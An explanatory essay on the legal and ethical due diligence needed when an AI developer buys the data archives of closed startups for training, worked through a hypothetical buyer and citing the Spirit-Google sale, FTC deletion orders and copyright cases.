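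In August, Google outbid Mercor for the records of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt US carrier, with a $10 million offer. Companies that haven't failed get offers too. Mercor offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its internal records eight days after Warmly announced that a larger company would acquire it. The founder refused. WIRED reviewed data brokers' pitches offering companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million, according to a second *Media Monitor* from Newsroom America (2026).

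The people who wrote the messages rarely have a say. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected that a Slack archive is "not generic data" because it concerns "identifiable people". His organisation has urged closer oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The lawyer Greg Ewing called the data "legally radioactive". The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa thinks employers should get workers' express consent before selling their data, but no federal law requires this.

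### Tracing the data to its first collector

Suppose Dogwood next wants the archive of Elm, a closed startup that made scheduling software for lift repair companies. Elm is asking $60,000 for 100,000 items:

- 30,000 company documents, including code and support tickets
- 50,000 messages between its twelve employees
- 20,000 files from clients, which Elm promised to keep confidential

One of those clients was the lift repair company, so its breakdown file is in the archive.

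Dogwood should begin with provenance, meaning where each part of the archive came from and what permissions applied each time it changed hands. A seller can pass on only the rights it has. If Elm bought a set of lift manuals from a reseller that had scraped them, Elm's receipt proves that it paid, but the reseller may have had no rights to sell. Dogwood has to go back to the manufacturer that wrote the manuals. If Dogwood can't trace an item to whoever first made or collected it, the safe course is to leave it out.

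SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* advertises "verified data provenance", meaning that every dataset comes from a real company that went through a real dissolution. That protects a buyer against an invented seller, but not against a real company like Elm, which has no right to sell the breakdown file.

A company doesn't gain new rights to its data by closing down. Constantin (2026) makes this point about Europe in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*. SpaceX could not rely on a defunct startup there to sell customer records that the startup never had a right to sell.

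### Listing everyone with a claim

Dogwood next needs a list of people who could object to the sale. For Elm's archive it would include:

- freelancers who wrote code for Elm and never assigned the copyright
- publishers whose market reports Elm bought
- clients who supplied files in confidence
- employees, and anyone else whose private life comes up in the messages
- a bank that lent money to Elm with its assets as security
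- the companies that host the data

Buyers can easily overlook the rules of the company that hosts the data. According to McLaughlin and Palazzolo's *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*, Slack stopped other software firms from searching or storing its users' messages even when the customer agreed. A seller may therefore own its messages and still break Slack's rules by letting a buyer's software collect them. The seller may avoid this problem by exporting the messages itself and handing over the files, if Slack's terms allow that.

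The flight attendants' union objected to the Spirit sale on privacy grounds. Pilots' unions and an airline lobby group opposed including confidential safety information, as ch-aviation's *US unions oppose Spirit-Google safety data sale* reports. Airlines collect some of that information by promising not to punish staff who report mistakes, so a sale could discourage pilots at other airlines from reporting theirs.

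US bankruptcy law provides for a consumer privacy ombudsman when a sale of customers' personal data might break the seller's own privacy policy. In Spirit's case, the ombudsman said in October that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect millions of consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. But the statute covers only data that people provide when they buy something for personal or household use, which leaves out employees' data. And a startup that dissolves without going bankrupt has no ombudsman or judge, so if Dogwood doesn't check Elm's archive, probably nobody will.

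### Reading each agreement

Dogwood can now collect the contracts behind each part of the archive and look for six kinds of clause.

| Clause | What Dogwood hopes to find | What the clause cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Staff and freelancers assigned their work to Elm | Give Elm rights in anything they copied from others |
| Permitted purpose | Elm may use the data for AI training, or for any purpose | Let anyone other than Elm use it |
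| Sublicensing | Elm may license the data to others | Give Dogwood wider rights than Elm has |
| Confidentiality | An exception for this sale, or a promise that has expired | Waive the copyright in the same document |
| Deletion | Elm has no duty to delete, or has already done so | Take data back out of a trained model |
| Change of control | Elm may transfer the contract if it is sold or closes | Turn permission for one purpose into permission for another |

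Even sellers who wrote most of their own material may not own all of it. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 Google invited some Android developers to license the code behind their apps and assured them that they would keep all their intellectual property. That promise covers only the rights a developer already has, so it doesn't help if a freelancer wrote the payment screen and kept the copyright in it.

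Under the lift repair company's contract, Elm may use the company's file "solely to provide the scheduling service", must keep it confidential, and must destroy it when the service ends. Any one of these terms would rule out the sale. The service has ended, so Elm should already have destroyed the file.

Dogwood also has to decide whether to buy Elm's shares or only its archive. If it buys the shares, Elm will still exist and its contracts will continue, except where a client may cancel because the owner has changed. If it buys only the archive, the contracts don't automatically transfer with it. US courts generally won't let a company transfer a non-exclusive copyright licence without the owner's consent, so the archive may contain market reports that Dogwood can't lawfully copy, even though Elm could lawfully read them.

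Dogwood gains little by not reading the lift company's contract, and loses the chance to remove the file. Once it has read the contract, it can't claim that it had no reason to know the file was secret, but a folder labelled "client confidential" would probably have given it reason to know anyway. Copyright infringement doesn't require knowledge at all. Ross, the legal research startup, lost its case over headnotes that its contractor had copied.

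### Whether "improve our services" covers training

Many contracts don't mention AI. Elm's standard terms allow it to use customers' content "to improve our services", and Elm says this covers training.

Contract wording varies a good deal. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. OpenAI's terms allow it to use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services". Replit's terms let the coding platform use content in public apps to improve its service, "including but not limited to developing or training large language models".

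Replit's wording is explicit about training. OpenAI's is less explicit, but its service is an AI model, and customers could reasonably expect the company to improve a model by training it. But Elm sold a calendar, and a lift company that accepted its terms in 2019 probably expected Elm to fix bugs or plan shorter routes. Courts ask what reasonable parties would have understood the words to mean, and when two readings are equally plausible, they often choose the one less favourable to whoever drafted the terms.

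Elm could fairly answer that it chose broad words so that it wouldn't have to predict every technique. A model that estimates how long a repair will take would improve its scheduling, and nothing in the clause restricts how Elm does that. This is a good argument for letting Elm train its own scheduling model, but it doesn't help Dogwood, whose office agent isn't one of Elm's services. Selling customers' files earns Elm money but doesn't improve its software. Even Replit's explicit clause describes what Replit may do to improve its own service, so it would be a weak basis for selling the same content to another developer.

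Dogwood should therefore treat "improve our services" as giving it no rights. If it wants customers' content, it needs either a clause that permits both training and passing the data to others, or new permission from the customers.

### Terms that changed after the data was collected

Elm can also show the terms it posted on its website in 2025, which allow it to sell customers' content for AI training. Most of the content in the archive is older than those terms.

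A company usually can't change a contract just by editing a web page. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a phone company posted new terms without telling a customer. The Ninth Circuit held that the customer hadn't agreed to them, because people have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. A clause that lets the company change its terms at any time doesn't fully solve the problem, since some courts refuse to enforce a promise that one side can rewrite retroactively.

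The FTC has also objected to such changes where they affect consumers. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, promised not to share customers' information, then began renting it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair, and Gateway agreed to get customers' consent in future and give up the $4,608 it had earned. In February 2024 the FTC warned that quietly changing terms to allow AI training on data already collected could also be unfair or deceptive.

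Public reaction can change a company's terms faster than a regulator can. In August 2023, users of Zoom, a video-calling service, noticed terms that seemed to let the company train AI on their calls. Within days, Zoom rewrote the terms to rule that out.

Dogwood should match each item with the terms that applied when Elm received it. Dogwood can rely on a later version only if the customer agreed to it, for example by ticking a box when renewing in 2025, and that version clearly covers older content. Elm's new terms would probably not override its separately negotiated confidentiality agreement with the lift repair company.

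### Warranties, indemnities and audit rights

Diligence never finds everything, so Dogwood will also want promises from Elm about what remains.

A **warranty** is a promise that something is true, such as "Elm has the right to license this archive for AI training". If the statement is false, Dogwood can claim damages without proving that Elm lied. Sellers often try to add "as far as we know", which leaves the buyer to pay for any defect the seller didn't know about. Dogwood should resist this, because Elm is better placed to know how it got its files. But even an unqualified warranty can't give Elm a right that it lacks, and it doesn't bind the lift repair company, which can still sue Dogwood.

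An **indemnity** is a promise to cover the buyer's losses if somebody else makes a claim. It is worth only what the seller can pay. Elm will pass the $60,000 to its creditors and investors and then cease to exist, leaving nobody to pay Dogwood. An indemnity from a broker that stays in business would be worth more, as long as the contract doesn't cap it too low. Treude quotes terms in which Anthropic limits its total liability to a user to the greater of what the user paid and $100. Under a similar cap, Dogwood could recover at most $60,000, whatever it lost. Dogwood should also check who indemnifies whom, because several of the coding tools that Treude studied require the user to indemnify the provider.

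If no solvent company will give an indemnity, Dogwood can hold back part of the price for a year or two and keep it if someone makes a claim. Elm's creditors can't reach that money, but it is the most that Dogwood will get. No indemnity prevents a judge from ordering Dogwood to stop using the data.

**Audit rights** let one party inspect the other's records. If a supplier delivers new data every month, the buyer can use these rights to examine a sample of contracts each year. They would be useless with Elm after the sale, because none of its staff would be left to find a missing agreement. Dogwood should get copies of the contracts along with the archive and question the founders before it pays them.

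### What survives from a $60,000 archive

Dogwood goes through the archive and finds these problems:

- 5,000 company documents are reports Elm bought or code by freelancers who never assigned it.
- All 20,000 client files are confidential, and 3,000 documents and 12,000 messages quote from them.
- Another 1,000 documents and 14,000 messages concern people's health, pay, discipline or private lives.

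| After the check for | Company documents | Staff messages | Client files | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
| Ownership | 25,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 95% |
| Confidentiality and purpose | 22,000 | 38,000 | 0 | 60% |
| Personal content | 21,000 | 24,000 | 0 | 45% |

Masking names would not solve the problem with the client files. Mercor's *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI* says that the company's software masks more than 60 types of sensitive identifier and that the masked data falls outside most rules on personal data. If the masking works, it removes many of the privacy-law concerns. But the same page says the software preserves "business context and structure", and the lift repair company's business context is the confidential information. Masking can also fail. Bobby Samuels, whose company Protege vets data for sale to AI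 developers, warned that careless anonymisation could expose individuals to the buyer and later in a model's output.

If Dogwood skipped the checks and trained on everything, it might estimate its expected liability by multiplying the chance of each claim by the cost of that claim, including legal fees and retraining.

| Who might claim | Chance | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 8% | $900,000 | $72,000 |
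| Staff | 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Freelancers and publishers | 10% | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | | | $90,000 |

The $60,000 archive really costs $150,000, or $1.50 an item. Dogwood might still be tempted to buy it because, if the three risks are independent, the chance that nobody claims is 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 79%. But a few buyers who took this gamble would face a bill fifteen times the price of the archive. Holding back $15,000 of the price would hardly help, because a 21% chance of recovering $15,000 is worth about $3,200.

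Suppose a review costs $15,000 and cuts the expected liability to $9,000, because it always misses a few confidential items. At the full asking price, the 45,000 remaining items would cost a total of $84,000, or $1.87 each. That is worse than buying without a review, so Dogwood has to use the findings to negotiate a lower price. If it pays for only the 45% of items it can use, the price falls to $27,000 and the total to $51,000, or $1.13 per item.

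Even $27,000 may be too much, because Dogwood had to throw out the records most useful for training an agent, the ones that follow a client's problem from the first complaint to the repair.

### Why a defect is hard to cure after training

If Dogwood finds the breakdown file before training, it can just delete it. Finding it afterward is a much bigger problem, because nobody can reliably remove one file's influence from a model without retraining it.

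Some developers hope to fix such problems afterwards by filtering what a model produces or by training it to forget. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither method can undo an infringement, because a developer infringes the moment it copies a work without permission. Later deletion may reduce the damages, but the owner can still sue. They argue that this holds even if the fix leaves the model behaving exactly as if it had never seen the work. They also say that a developer that deletes its files after training keeps the advantage it gained from them.

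The argument is sound about timing, but it assumes that training without permission infringes copyright. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both found training to be fair use on the facts before them, and if the copying was lawful, there is no infringement to cure. Dogwood couldn't rely on fair use for the breakdown file, because fair use is not a defence to a claim that it took a trade secret.

The same reasoning suggests that a licence signed after training covers only later use. A US appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Davis v. Blige* (2007). Sharice Davis sued over songs on an album by the singer Mary J. Blige, saying that she had co-written them. Her alleged co-writer then transferred his rights to one of the defendants, with effect from a date before the alleged infringement. The court held that the transfer could not defeat Davis's claim, because a licence or transfer cannot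 apply retroactively.

An owner can still give up their own claim for past use, usually in return for money, in an agreement called a release. So Dogwood can settle the claims for its past use if it finds everyone who has one and each of them agrees. But it will have less bargaining power than it had before training. At that point, the breakdown file might have been worth $2,000 to Dogwood, which could have done without it. If retraining the model would cost $400,000 and a court might order it, the lift company can ask for far more than $2,000.

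Utsunomiya and colleagues recommend saving frequent copies of a model during training, so the developer can resume from the last copy made before the bad data. This would save Dogwood a lot of money if it trained on the riskiest archives last.

The FTC has sometimes required companies to delete models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled some users about whether face recognition was switched on, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In 2021 Everalbum agreed to delete the models it had built with users' photos. The company formerly known as Weight Watchers accepted similar terms in 2022 over children's data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did so in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

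These cases all settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that contested it. They concerned consumers' personal data and fairly specialised systems, and none required anyone to destroy a large general-purpose model. The orders last a long time. Everalbum's runs for twenty years, until 2041. But in July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review past orders that burden AI development, and that December the agency cancelled one against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. The Rytr order did not require deleting a model, so its cancellation leaves the deletion orders in place, but it suggests that the FTC is less eager to impose new ones. The lift repair company couldn't obtain an FTC order in any case, and would have to ask a court to restrain Dogwood.

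### Who owns a model trained on private data

A contract can settle in advance who will own the model. *Position* (Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov, 2026) proposes a rule for universities that do research with a company's data. The rule grew out of a project to train an AI negotiator on millions of real bargaining conversations from an online marketplace. The project stalled for months while lawyers exchanged drafts, because the researchers needed to publish and the company wanted to own everything they developed.

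Under the proposed rule, ownership depends on whether a model has been trained on the company's data. The university owns the equations, code and untrained models, which it publishes. It also owns models trained only on public or simulated data. Once a model has been trained on the company's data, the company owns its weights, whoever designed the model. The researchers may use those weights to test their methods and report results, but may not sell or release them. If they further train a public model on the company's data, the original stays public and the company owns the new version.

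The rule is easy to apply because the parties need to know only whether the data went into training. They don't have to work out how much the model learned from it, which is what makes most claims over trained models hard to settle. The rule works well when one company supplies all the private data. For example, the lift repair company could hire Dogwood to adapt a public model to its breakdown file and keep the adapted model.

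This rule would work badly for the sale of archives. If Dogwood trained on Elm's archive and fifty others, 51 companies would own the same weights, and a company that supplied one harmless memo would have as large a claim as one that supplied a million engineering records. A contract containing the rule would also bind only those who signed it. If Elm agreed that Dogwood should own the model, the clients whose files were used to train it would keep every claim they had before.

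### The employees in the archive

Suppose Dogwood does all this properly and buys the remaining 45,000 items for $27,000. More than half of them are messages between Elm's twelve employees. Under their employment contracts, Elm owns whatever they write on its systems. Nobody promised to keep the messages private, so the sale wrongs no one under the contract framing.

The employees might see it differently. They were writing to colleagues about shared work, most of them before anyone bought such messages. Helen Nissenbaum judges a new use of information by whether it fits the norms under which people shared it. Employees generally expect that a manager might read their messages, but few would have expected an AI developer to train on them after the company had closed. Masking their names reduces the risk of embarrassment, but the use is just as unexpected.

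Elm's engineers could also complain about the money. SimpleClosure tells founders, "You built something real. You should get value out of it," and the engineers helped build it too. Elm can reply that it paid them for their work and that it owes the money to the creditors who receive it. That reply is good for the code, which the engineers were hired to write. It is weaker for the messages, which are valuable to Dogwood because they show how people do their jobs and may help it sell an agent that does those jobs instead.

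Spirit's flight attendants had more success contesting a data deal than most employees could. Their union, the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, called the original plan "adding insult to injury" (Hong, 2026). Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* reports that experts said the union's objection raised new legal questions. The bankruptcy court never had to answer them, because the union withdrew its objection on November 9, 2026, after Google agreed to better terms. The union's *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026) calls the result a historic win.

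Google agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary and safety records, and identity documents. It also promised not to try to re-identify anyone, and agreed to let an independent assessor, whom the union would help choose, review the masked data. The judge approved the sale on November 17 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, doubted that the protections would last, because each time somebody copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, people get a new chance to work out who is in it.

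The union won this without showing that its members owned any of the emails. It had lawyers, a judge to appeal to and the support of 121 members of Congress. Elm's twelve employees have none of these, so how Dogwood treats them depends largely on what it considers fair. Dogwood could ask Elm to write to them and leave out the messages of anyone who objects. It could also suggest that Elm share with them the part of the price paid for the messages. The messages make up 24,000 of the 45,000 items, so that part is $14,400 of the $27,000, or $1,200 for each employee. Elm's creditors would probably refuse, and nothing in Elm's contracts would entitle the employees to demand the money.
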